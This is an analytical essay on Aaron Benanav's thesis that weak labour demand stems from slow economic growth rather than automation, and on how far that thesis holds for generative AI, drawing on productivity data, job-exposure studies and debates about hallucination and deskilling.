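# Aaron Benanav's stagnation thesis applied to generative AI and large language models

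## What is Benanav's stagnation thesis?

Aaron Benanav's stagnation thesis is that demand for labour is weak because economies grow slowly, not because machines destroy jobs faster than they used to. It is the central claim of the short book *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), which grew out of Benanav's doctoral research and expands two New Left Review articles. Benanav is an American social theorist who did graduate work with the Marxist historian Robert Brenner at the University of California, according to a New Statesman profile, and who by 2023 taught sociology at Syracuse University.

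Benanav developed the thesis against a theory that he calls the automation discourse. The first of the two articles, in New Left Review's *NLR 119* (2019), reduces that theory to four propositions:

1. Ever more advanced machines are already displacing workers, and "technological unemployment" is rising as a result.
2. This displacement is a sign that a largely automated society is close, in which machines will do nearly all work.
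3. Such a society ought to free people from toil, but most people must work in order to live, so the dream may turn into a nightmare.
4. Only a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, can prevent a catastrophe of mass unemployment.

Benanav's targets come from across the political spectrum. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote *The Second Machine Age* (2014), and the futurist Martin Ford wrote *Rise of the Robots* (2015). Andrew Yang ran for US president on a basic-income platform with the support of the former union leader Andy Stern. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Peter Frase and Aaron Bastani hoped that automation would open a way out of capitalism.

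In *Дискурс автоматизации*, a Russian translation of the book's first chapter, Benanav (2022) distinguishes automation proper, which replaces a kind of labour altogether, from technology that makes each worker more productive. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. When a shop installs four self-checkout tills under one attendant, it may have replaced the cashier or given one cashier three more machines to run. Either change can eliminate jobs, and Benanav focuses on whether output grows fast enough to make up for the loss.

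### From full factories to bad jobs

Benanav agrees with the automation theorists that there is too little demand for labour, but disagrees with them about the cause. *Automation and the Future of Work—2* attributes the low demand to a slowdown of economic growth that began in the 1970s.

Benanav's argument starts with manufacturing. American producers had few serious competitors after the Second World War, but then Germany and Japan built up their industries, followed by South Korea and Taiwan, Southeast Asia and finally China (Benanav and Finn, 2023, *Automation Isn’t the Cause of Unemployment*, an interview in Jacobin). More efficient suppliers joined the world market, but the less efficient ones did not leave it, an argument Benanav takes from Brenner (Horgan, 2021, *Android paranoia*). This created overcapacity, meaning that factories could make more than the world would buy at profitable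 prices. Prices fell, then profit rates, and firms invested less in new plant, so output grew more slowly. Productivity growth slowed less, because a firm in a glutted market has to become more efficient to survive (Socialist Project, *Post-Capitalist Futures*).

Once output per worker grows faster than output, a sector sheds workers. A reader's notes on the book, on the website Anagora, reproduce its figures for manufacturing, as average growth per year:

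| Country | Measure | 1950–73 | 1974–2000 | 2001–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Output | 4.4% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| | Productivity | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| | Employment | 1.2% | −0.2% | −1.8% |
| Germany | Output | 7.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| | Productivity | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| | Employment | 1.8% | −1.1% | −0.2% |
| Japan | Output | 14.9% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| | Productivity | 10.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
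| | Employment | 4.3% | −0.6% | −1.1% |

American factories raised productivity at almost the same rate in all three periods, while their output growth collapsed. In Germany and Japan, productivity growth fell by more than half, but manufacturing still lost workers. Anyone who looks only at the job losses will suspect that automation caused them.

No other sector took over as an engine of growth. Workers moved into services, which employ 74 percent of workers in high-income countries and 52 percent worldwide, according to the book's estimates, quoted in The Nation's *Labor Without Love*. Benanav borrows from the economist William Baumol, who observed that productivity generally rises slowly in services. Benanav and Marx use teaching as the example in *Chatbots Won’t Take Many Jobs*, an April 2023 podcast mostly about ChatGPT. A school system that wants to teach more children has to hire more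 teachers, and parents even treat a high ratio of teachers to pupils as a mark of quality.

The shift into services lowers average productivity growth. If productivity rises by 3 percent a year in factories and 1 percent in services, an economy that is 40 percent manufacturing and 60 percent services grows more productive by about 1.8 percent a year. With 10 percent in manufacturing and 90 percent in services, the rate falls to about 1.2 percent, even if the pace of invention in each sector stays the same. This is roughly how Benanav reconciles smartphones and machine learning with slow growth. The gains are real, but the growing share of services outweighs them.

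On this account, slow growth leads to underemployment (work that is insecure, badly paid or short of hours) rather than mass unemployment, because few people can afford to stay out of work for long. *A Low Demand For Labor* (Benanav, 2020), an extract from the book, describes how governments cut unemployment benefits and labour protections from the 1970s onwards, so that people who lost jobs took worse ones. Between 1985 and 2013, the share of non-standard jobs, such as temporary and part-time work, rose from 21 to 34 percent in France and from 25 to 39 percent in Germany, but only from 30 to 34 percent in Britain. In the United States, where employers can dismiss most staff at will, the pressure affected pay instead. Real median wages grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1995 and 2013, while productivity grew by 1.8 percent.

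Technology plays a secondary role in this account. Benanav's example of spectacular job destruction is farming, which employed 47 percent of Italian workers and 42 percent of Japanese workers in 1950 but under 5 percent in both countries by 2010, after fertilisers, hybrid crops and machinery had transformed it. In *La automatización y el futuro del trabajo*, a Spanish extract from the book, Benanav (2023) also concedes that technical change can destroy jobs on a massive scale when the economy around it grows slowly, as in American manufacturing between 2000 and 2010. The thesis is therefore compatible with a good deal of automation, but Benanav denies that automation has sped up and that a speed-up explains the shortage of work.

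### Why productivity is the test

The argument depends on an identity. Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so for small changes

growth in hours ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity.

In one hypothetical economy, output grows by 5 percent a year and productivity by 4 percent, so hours of work grow by 1 percent. In another, output and productivity both grow by 1.5 percent, so hours do not grow at all. Demand for labour is weaker in the second economy even though technical change is less than half as fast. If the number of people who need work rises by 1 percent a year in both, the first economy can employ the additional workers at the usual hours, while the second has to divide a fixed amount of work among more people.

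The subtraction does not show what causes what. Higher productivity can raise output, for instance by making goods cheaper. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, describe four ways automation can create demand for labour elsewhere, though they also found that it displaces workers and reduces labour's share of income. Benanav therefore needs the overcapacity argument, or something like it, to explain why output failed to keep up.

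The automation and stagnation theories both predict a shortage of work, so employment figures cannot distinguish them, but they differ on productivity. If machines were replacing people across the economy, output per hour of human work would rise steeply. Under stagnation, output and productivity would both grow slowly. Benanav stressed in the conversation with Marx that the productivity statistic does not measure what workers contribute. It is output divided by human hours, so it captures the effects of machines that replace people as well as machines that assist them.

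The test can miss job losses within a single sector. If machines displaced many workers from that sector into low-productivity services, average productivity growth would still look weak, as in the example of factories and services above. Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) similarly objects that one cannot infer the spread of a technology from past global aggregates. Weak productivity growth is strong evidence against the claim that work in general is disappearing, but weaker evidence against the claim that particular groups of workers are losing good jobs to machines.

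### Productivity in the 2010s

Benanav told Marx that the 2010s, the decade of the great robot scare, had the slowest productivity growth since modern measurement began in the 1940s. This is right for the United States. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put growth in private business at 1.1 percent a year for 2010–19, the slowest decade on record, against an average of 2.4 percent from 1950 to 2009. *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), also shows slow growth, at 1.4 percent a year for 2007–19 against 2.1 percent for 1947–2019. In an earlier comparison of whole business cycles, BLS found only one as weak as the years after 2007, a six-quarter cycle in the early 1980s.

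The figure may not be strong evidence of stagnation. Gordon and Sayed argue that firms cut too many staff in the Great Recession, which pushed measured productivity up at first and held it down later, as they rehired. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) describes these as "excess layoffs" by firms that panicked. Gordon and Sayed calculate that without this effect, growth in 2010–19 would have been 1.9 percent a year, and they conclude that worries about American stagnation went too far. Their correction weakens Benanav's case more than it helps the automation theorists. It makes the decade look much less stagnant, but 1.9 percent is still below the post-war average, so it offers no sign of a machine-driven surge.

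According to BLS, American business output grew by 42 percent between 1998 and 2013 while hours worked did not grow at all. This is weaker evidence against Benanav's thesis than it first appears, because the growth comes to about 2.4 percent a year, the same productivity growth that Gordon and Sayed report for 1950–2009. Productivity kept to its long-run pace, and output grew no faster than productivity. Productivity did grow faster in the years when American factories began to shed workers quickly, averaging 3.3 percent a year for 1998–2005 according to BLS.

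Benanav also said in the podcast that revised data showed zero productivity growth in US manufacturing over the 2010s. The business-sector figures cannot settle whether this is true. If it is, it strengthens the case against the robot scare, but it is hard to reconcile with the book's figure of 3.2 percent annual growth for 2001–17. Either almost all of that growth came in the first decade, or the revisions would lower the figure.

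### Objections

Daniel Finn put two of the standard objections to Benanav in the 2023 interview. The first is that later growth looks slow only in comparison with the abnormal boom of 1950 to 1973. Benanav agreed that the boom was exceptional, but said that growth has since fallen decade by decade in many countries and that rates after 2000 are lower than those before the boom. The second objection is that new industrial countries also become new markets, as China has for German exporters. Benanav replied that overcapacity slows growth but does not stop it, and that the long decline in growth across the rich countries continued despite these new markets.

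*Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik 2016) instead attributes the loss of factory jobs to globalisation and labour-saving technology together, and finds that manufacturing in the advanced economies held its share of output surprisingly well at constant prices. Benanav usually measures deindustrialisation by manufacturing's share of employment. If that share falls while manufacturing's share of output holds, productivity must be rising faster in factories than elsewhere. Slow output growth can explain why the absolute number of factory jobs fell, but it explains less of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment. City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market* accepts that output stalled while automation did not accelerate, but blames American public policy, so one can accept Benanav's arithmetic without accepting Brenner's theory of overcapacity.

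Another dispute is whether governments could restore growth. Benanav argues that deficit spending has slowed the decline but not reversed it, and points out that public debt fell relative to GDP between 1950 and 1973 and rose afterwards. Horgan doubts this reasoning and cites Alexis Moraitis and Jack Copley, who argue that debt-financed spending did not go toward raising ordinary people's purchasing power, so the effect of directly boosting demand was never tested.

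The longest critique, *Swan Song of the Ultraleft* (Sublation Magazine, 2022), argues that Benanav predicts permanent stagnation without a mechanism that would make it permanent, which Brenner's theory does not supply either. It also argues that Benanav counts workers as if the working week were fixed, so his theory leaves out underemployment, which it needs to explain. Stating the identity in hours, as above, answers part of that objection. A more damaging objection is that unemployment also depends on how many people seek work, and in ageing countries that number may shrink faster than the demand for workers.

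Events soon partly supported this objection. The 2020 extract forecast that pandemic unemployment would turn into underemployment and greater inequality during a weak recovery. But by late 2021 American firms were closing because they lacked staff, workers were quitting in large numbers and wages were rising quickly. The Sublation reviewer compared the forecast with the outcome and found that the economy had too few workers.

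When Marx raised the tight labour market in April 2023, Benanav attributed it to reopened businesses meeting pent-up demand after long closures, and to a shortage of workers. He did not think it reflected extraordinary demand for labour. About two and a half million people, he said, were missing from the US labour force. Some had retired early for fear of infection, some had left cities they could no longer afford, and others had died or had long COVID. Others had stopped working to look after children, the elderly or the sick because paid care cost too much.

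This explanation adequately answers the automation theorists, since restaurants would be unlikely to run short of waiters if robots were taking everyone's jobs. It gives less support to the stagnation thesis. Most of it concerns labour supply, which the Sublation reviewer accuses Benanav of neglecting. The rest concerns demand, and Benanav mentioned in the same answer that the pandemic had boosted people's incomes and savings. That suggests that extra money can tighten a labour market even in a slow-growing economy, at least for a while, which is closer to Horgan's view of stimulus than to Benanav's.

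## What has Benanav said about ChatGPT and later models?

Benanav has published little on generative AI. His New Statesman essay, *Is AI-led job displacement about to reshape the economy?*, and his podcast with Marx both date from April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CNBC printed a few of his comments that August. His latest and fullest account is *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (Benanav 2025), a preface to the Brazilian edition of *Automation and the Future of Work* that the publisher Verso posted on 9 June 2025.

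Benanav expects chatbots to change many jobs but eliminate few. He devotes much of his argument to attacking studies that estimate how many jobs computers could do.

### Where 47, 9 and 49 percent come from

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers. They worked from a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and marked each as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine database scores for obstacles to automation, such as the need for manual dexterity, originality or persuasion.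 They used the classifier to extend the 70 human judgements to 702 occupations, giving each a probability of automation.

An OECD working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Two bookkeepers may do different tasks, and an occupation that looks automatable on average often includes tasks that are hard to automate. After allowing for this, the researchers classed an average of only 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries as automatable, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

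Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, were researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, and they measured task exposure. Their raters judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. Some tasks passed this test with ChatGPT alone. Others would pass only if someone first built additional software around the model. The share of US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed depends almost entirely on how one counts this second group:

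- 3 percent if it does not count at all
- about 19 percent if each such task counts as half a task
- up to 49 percent if it counts in full

Benanav always quotes the last figure, which assumes that someone builds all the software the raters imagined.

### Exposure and job loss

None of these studies forecasts how many jobs will disappear. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) describes Frey and Osborne's paper as more of a thought exercise than a forecast. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them, so a task counts as exposed even if the same employee still does it, in half the time.

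Benanav's descriptions of the figures are looser than the papers, and they vary from one statement to the next:

| Figure | What it measures | How Benanav described it |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (2013) | US employment at risk from computers | Jobs that "would disappear" (April 2023); US jobs "vulnerable" to machine learning (June 2025) |
| 9% (2016) | Automatable jobs, average of 21 countries | Less than 10% of US jobs "likely to be automated" (April 2023) |
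| 14% (2018) | Jobs in 32 countries with at least a 70% chance of automation | Jobs at high risk, in a reanalysis dated 2017 (June 2025) |
| 49% (2023) | US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed, upper estimate | Jobs that language models "threaten" (April 2023); share of "workers' tasks" exposed (June 2025) |

The 14 percent comes from a second OECD paper, and Benanav leaves out part of its result. According to press coverage reproduced by beSpacific, another 32 percent of jobs had a 50 to 70 percent chance of automation. Together, the two groups make up 46 percent of jobs, so whether this paper supports a lower figure than the famous 47 percent depends on how likely automation must be for a job to count as at risk.

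Benanav also argues in the 2025 essay that both the 2013 and 2023 studies treated an occupation as doomed once computers could do enough of its tasks, "typically more than 50 percent". But in the 2013 study, Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if computers could do all of its tasks. *GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 study, uses 50 percent as a convenient cutoff for reporting results and does not suggest that jobs disappear beyond it.

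In the podcast, Benanav ridiculed both teams for asking the technology which jobs it could take. This is unfair to Frey and Osborne, whose classifier only extrapolated from human labels. Eloundou and colleagues did have GPT-4 rate tasks, but they treat the human ratings as their main results, and the 49 percent figure comes from those ratings.

The rest of the critique holds up better. Benanav objects that the raters knew computers but not the jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues largely concede this. Their raters came from a narrow range of occupations, and barbers, surprisingly, ended up with fairly high exposure. The researchers also doubt whether occupations can be broken down into tasks at all, and admit that if they can't, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Human and machine raters agreed in 81 percent of cases on whether ChatGPT alone could halve the time for a task, but this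 is less impressive than it looks. Each side marked only about 15 percent of tasks as exposed, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75 percent of the time.

Benanav traces the weakness to the method's origin in studies of which jobs could move to lower-paid workers abroad. Those workers have human minds, so it is reasonable to assume that they can do most of what an American employee does, but assuming the same of a computer is much riskier. Frey and Osborne confirm that they borrowed the method, and report that some of the earlier rankings had placed lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move offshore and telephone operators among the hardest.

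### Has the 49 percent shrunk?

In the New Statesman essay, Benanav predicted that further research would cut the 49 percent estimate to "10 per cent of jobs or less", as the OECD had cut Frey and Osborne's 47 percent to 9. This has not happened. In *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms*, Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025) examined 7,894 listed American companies and estimated that in the average firm, language models could affect about 17 percent of workers' tasks on their own and about 47 percent with partial integration into other software. These estimates show no sign of such a drop, but they reuse the 2023 ratings, so they are not a fresh test. They also measure shares of tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the 49 percent, which is a share of workers.

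A new test would probably find more exposure. The raters of early 2023 judged models from before GPT-4, and the technology improved quickly afterwards. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard software-engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. The comparison with the OECD was also weaker than Benanav assumed, because the OECD researchers got their low figure by looking at tasks instead of whole occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues already rated tasks, although they too ignored differences between workers in the same occupation.

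Benanav may have meant that no more than 10 percent of jobs would actually disappear. That prediction is more defensible, but the 49 percent figure was never a measure of job losses. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson still saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

Benanav's argument is stronger on the previous round of forecasts. He points out in the 2025 essay that by 2020, employment had grown in most of the supposedly doomed occupations, such as driving and food preparation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives a similar example, an occupational group that grew by 19 percent in the seven years after Frey and Osborne's paper. However, Frey and Osborne wrote of "the next decade or two", which runs to 2033.

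### Why a changed job need not vanish

Benanav argues that the tasks that make up a job vary between firms and even more between countries, while the government database records only an average for each occupation. Film crews in Hollywood, for example, work differently from those in Mumbai or Lagos. In the 2010s Volkswagen added robots to its assembly lines while Toyota removed some, because Toyota wanted its factories to respond faster to changes in sales. Laws, wages and union agreements also affect which tasks a firm hands to machines.

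When machines take over tasks, the job usually changes but survives. Dockers once carried cargo and now operate cranes. Benanav can name only a few occupations that have nearly disappeared, among them lift operators, film projectionists and travel agents. Mainstream economists now often make the same distinction between tasks and jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

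Even if an occupation survives, some of its workers may lose their jobs. If software does half the work of ten paralegals, the firm may keep only five of them. Whether it does depends on how much more legal work clients buy once it becomes cheaper. Benanav made this point to Marx using the example of programmers.

Suppose that AI tools raise each programmer's output by 20 percent, and that prices fall in proportion, to 1/1.2 of their old level. The response of buyers depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If ε is constant, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 1.2^ε. Since each programmer now produces 1.2 times as much, the number of programmers changes by a factor of

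1.2^ε ÷ 1.2 = 1.2^(ε − 1).

If customers get the whole saving, employment falls by about 9 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and rises by 20 percent with an elasticity of 2. If firms keep prices the same and sales do not change, employment falls by about 17 percent.

Benanav said nobody knows which case applies, but he thought it "much more likely" that demand would rise, either a little or explosively. Programmers lose work if demand rises only a little, because the elasticity is then below 1, and gain work if it rises explosively.

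Early job figures do not settle the matter. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist David Autor points out that American employment of software developers peaked in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Announcements by single firms are no better evidence. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that Block cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and gave AI as the reason. But cheaper software could still lead other companies to hire.

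The example is also hard to reconcile with Benanav's account of manufacturing, in which productivity kept rising and goods became cheaper, but output grew too slowly to preserve the jobs. Software may be different, because people may want far more of it than they can now afford. But that is a claim about one market, and the stagnation thesis does not support it.

### Deskilling and surveillance

Benanav expects generative AI to reduce the quality of jobs more than their number. One way is through deskilling, or changing a job so that less trained, cheaper workers can do it. His example is the taxi trade, where experienced drivers used to earn more because they knew the back routes. Google Maps made that knowledge available to everyone, so anybody with a car and a licence could do a passable version of the job for Uber, at lower pay.

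Language models could do something similar with the text that skilled workers have put online. In the podcast, Benanav imagined programmers and legal writers with less training matching the output of skilled colleagues by correcting a chatbot's drafts. Building complex systems would still require experts, so the gap between good and bad jobs would widen. The National Academies report similarly treats the value of expertise as a more pressing concern than the total number of jobs.

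The evidence for the deskilling argument is mixed. Benanav cites preliminary studies in which generative AI raised productivity most among lower-skilled workers. An economist interviewed in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Economist* objects that two studies with this result, one of a software company and one of graduates doing writing tasks, do not represent the wider labour market. If AI lets beginners do expert work, employers should want more beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. This is early evidence against the deskilling argument but does not refute it, because young workers are not necessarily untrained.

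The other mechanism is surveillance, which Benanav connects to efficiency wages. Employers pay these above-market wages because they cannot fully observe how hard people work, and workers who could lose a better-paid job have a reason not to slack.

A simple version of the theory shows why monitoring matters. Suppose that slacking for a day saves a worker effort worth $20, and that the employer catches slackers one time in four and dismisses them. To deter slacking, the job has to be worth at least $80 more to the worker than the next best option, since a quarter of $80 is $20. If new software doubles the chance of getting caught, $40 is enough. The employer can then cut pay without losing any effort, even though the software hasn't replaced anyone.

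Benanav thinks this has already happened to long-haul truckers, whom firms can now track constantly. Generative AI could extend it to office work, because a model can read an employee's emails and documents and summarise their contribution for a manager. Benanav presented this as a possibility in 2023 and again in 2025, but gave no evidence that employers had yet used language models to lower wages.

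### Gradual change and political choice

Benanav expects all of this to take time. In the New Statesman essay, he notes that even the steam engine and the internet changed economies gradually, and he predicts the largest effects in programming, technical writing and legal writing. He also names hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as a lasting obstacle to wider use. His comments to CNBC, quoted in the Maxwell School's *Benanav Talks to CNBC About AI and the Future of Work* (2023), are milder still. He called technological change at work a story at least 200 years old, and said a chatbot could speed up formulaic grant applications and basic outlines of code.

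Benanav argues that societies can choose how technology changes work, because the same technology produces different jobs in different places. In the podcast, Benanav pointed to Scandinavia, where workers have more power and more say over new technology, and suggested that governments could ban companies from gathering certain data about their staff. Benanav also wanted a different kind of research, in which care workers, patients and engineers would design eldercare robots together, starting from problems the workers had noticed. The 2025 essay adds public investment as another way to steer technology, but does not describe a programme in detail.

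### What depends on the stagnation thesis

Most of these claims would still hold if rapid growth returned. Benanav's objections to exposure forecasts concern their method. Deskilling is an old theme in the study of management, and efficiency wages are a standard idea in labour economics. His case for political control over technology rests on comparisons between countries and on a view of what technology is for. A reader could accept all of these positions and still reject his account of why growth slowed.

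Stagnation matters more in the 2025 essay, where Benanav turns from jobs to investment. He argues that technology companies are betting on a "services revolution" that would finally raise productivity in health care, education and retail. For the investments to pay off, he says, productivity in rich countries would have to grow at rates last seen when Japan and China were catching up with the West. Benanav doubts that this will happen and expects the investment bubble to burst, but he gives no date and no calculation to support the required growth rate. Some of his evidence is economic, including a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that a transformative technology would show up in faster world growth. His technical arguments about the limits of neural networks come from AI researchers and do not draw on the stagnation thesis.

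The preface also explains stagnation differently from the book. It attributes slow growth to the shift into services, weakening population growth and low expectations of future markets, and does not mention the overcapacity in world manufacturing that was central to the original argument. This makes the thesis easier to accept for readers who doubt Brenner's theory of overcapacity. Generative AI is also a bigger challenge to this version of the thesis, because a technology that raised productivity in services would remove one of the main causes it gives for slow growth.

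Benanav's stagnation thesis also weakens his reassurance about jobs. In the New Statesman essay, he wrote that a healthy economy could easily absorb the loss of 10 percent of jobs, but added that the present economy is not healthy. Ten percent of the 138 million American jobs that Frey and Osborne examined is about 14 million. In a fast-growing economy, most of the people who lost those jobs might find comparable work, but if growth is slow, as Benanav argues, many would end up in worse jobs.

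## Is generative AI different from the machines the thesis was built on?

Robots, the machines behind the scare of the 2010s, were seldom used outside factories, and service firms bought almost none. In his podcast conversation with Marx, Benanav said that about half of Europe's robots work in the German car industry, and that most robots still just pick up heavy things and move them. Cost is one reason for their limited use. Benanav wrote in the 2025 preface that programming, fine-tuning and maintaining a robot typically costs three times as much as the robot itself, so only large firms making standardised goods could justify the expense.

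Language models avoid many of these obstacles. They run in data centres and reach workers through computers that offices already have. The same model can draft a contract, answer a customer and write code, and it improves with each release without the employer installing new machinery. Language models can also be used in services, where productivity growth is slow according to the stagnation thesis, and which employ 75 to 90 percent of workers in OECD countries on Benanav's figures. In an economy with a tenth of its workers in factories and the rest in services, raising factory productivity growth from 3 to 6 percent a year adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, while raising service productivity growth from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.9.

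Generative AI may also leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. In Benanav's history, people who lost factory jobs found worse ones in services. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of forecasts for the Carnegie Endowment, reports a related argument by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He argues that older machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as loading materials. AI, by contrast, has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, so a paralegal who loses a job may find that similar office jobs are disappearing too.

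In 2013 Frey and Osborne, who produced the 47 percent estimate, treated creative and social work as safe. Ten years later they revised that view in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, concluding that software can potentially automate any task people can do remotely. They expected telemarketers and call-centre operators to disappear, while work that depends on trust built in person would survive. They note that Amazon gives brands like Nestlé a human account manager but leaves smaller contracts to AI.

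Frey and Osborne's conclusion about jobs as a whole is close to Benanav's. They also compare language models to satellite navigation, and cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 percent when Uber entered a city. But they add a warning that Benanav's account lacks: a technology that at first only simplifies a job may later replace it. The first electric street lights had individual switches, which made lamplighting so easy that children could do it on their way to school. Then substations took over the switching, and demand for lamplighters collapsed.

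Editors at the teaching website Exploring Economics, who recommend Benanav's 2025 essay, similarly suggest that he underestimates how disruptive gradual changes to knowledge work could become over the long term. They offer one sentence and no evidence, but they identify a real gap, because Benanav's forecast concerns the "more immediate effects" of generative AI.

Nick Srnicek, one of the automation theorists Benanav criticised in 2019, does not appear to have answered him on generative AI. Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (2025) is about the companies and states competing over the technology. *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, a review of the book, notes that it does not directly answer whether AI will displace workers. Srnicek's view, as reported in the interview summary in Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, is nearly the same as Benanav's. He expects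 "not total job loss" but more surveillance and precarity unless politics changes.

### Is hallucination a fundamental limit?

In the New Statesman essay *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, Benanav (2023) argued that language models would struggle across the wider economy, partly because they hallucinate. Following the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he called hallucination "a fundamental limit of the technology" that would persist however much training data ChatGPT received.

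Hallucination has indeed persisted. Tawil described it in April 2026 as an unsolved problem, which some computer scientists think nobody can solve. Developers can reduce it, for instance by having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers.

In 2025 Benanav made a stronger claim, that neural networks struggle to generalise beyond their training data and fail at basic reasoning. The evidence on reasoning goes against him. Tawil reports that models have outperformed people in tests of medical and legal tasks, and that leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their coding. Benanav has more support on generalising. Ilya Sutskever, a key architect of ChatGPT, has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

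Models can also complete much longer tasks without help than they used to. The evaluator METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, after doubling roughly every seven months for six years.

These results also contradict part of Frey and Osborne's reassessment. In 2023, Frey and Osborne thought that, unless there were new breakthroughs, the best possible language models might not be far from those already available, because developers were running out of text and chips would improve more slowly. But developers did more than enlarge the models. Tawil lists better training methods and access to tools such as search engines among the sources of progress.

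Generative AI still invents facts, but it does well at coding because programs can be tested. If a program fails its tests, the model can try again. Frey and Osborne anticipated this in a footnote, writing that hallucinations are potentially fixable if there is a clear benchmark of truth. Mathematicians have such a benchmark in proof-checking languages like Lean, which reject any proof with an invalid step. Legal opinions and market forecasts have no such checker, so a person has to read them.

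The cost of that reading can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. A model drafts it, the employee spends c hours checking the draft, and if it turns out to be bad, writes the report from scratch. If drafts are good with probability p, the expected human time is

c + 10(1 − p) hours.

If a task takes ten hours by hand and checking the model's output takes two, raising the chance that the output is right from 50 to 90 percent cuts the expected time from seven hours to three. But if the check takes eight hours, even a model that is right 99 percent of the time saves less than two hours.

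Tawil reports very different results from two tests of professional work in the spring of 2026. On OpenAI's GDPval, which uses workplace tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's in 83 percent of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects lasting several days, the best system matched the human standard in 4.17 percent of cases. Both figures predate the models of late 2026, so the low score in particular may be out of date.

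Generative AI also has weaknesses other than hallucination. An employee learns from nearly every interaction, but the models that Tawil surveyed did not update themselves in response to feedback. This made it hard for them to acquire the tacit knowledge that many jobs require, and an employer may have to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

Marcus's premise therefore still describes the models accurately, but it no longer supports Benanav's conclusion. Errors slow the spread of AI into work that is hard to check, but AI already does difficult work when the results can be easily checked.

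### How much the remaining work limits the gain

A better reply to the "different technology" objection holds even if AI is powerful. Suppose software eliminates the tasks that take up 20 percent of the hours in a job. Work that took an hour now takes 0.8 hours, so output per hour rises by 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). More capable software cannot increase that gain if the remaining tasks take as long as before. If the software only halves the time spent on the first set of tasks, the gain is 11 percent.

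This limit weakens quickly as software takes over more of the job. Automating half the hours doubles output per hour worked. Going from 80 to 90 percent also doubles it, from five times the original level to ten. The bottleneck is a good reason to expect modest gains from partial automation, but a weak one if the automated share keeps growing.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist whom Benanav cites as a sceptic, applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that small savings on individual tasks add up in proportion to the tasks' weight in the economy:

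productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving
= 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

The estimated increase in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) is less than 0.07 percent a year over ten years, far too little to make much difference to a stagnating economy.

The method is sound for small changes, but its result depends on the share of tasks AI affects and the savings on each, and Acemoglu took both figures from research available at the time. If AI affected 20 percent of tasks and cut the cost of each by 30 percent, total costs would fall by 6 percent over ten years and productivity would grow by an extra 0.6 percent a year. If it affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, total costs would fall by a quarter and productivity would rise by a third, or 2.9 percent a year. These figures are illustrative, but 2.9 percent would exceed the average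 annual growth of American output per hour in the post-war decades.

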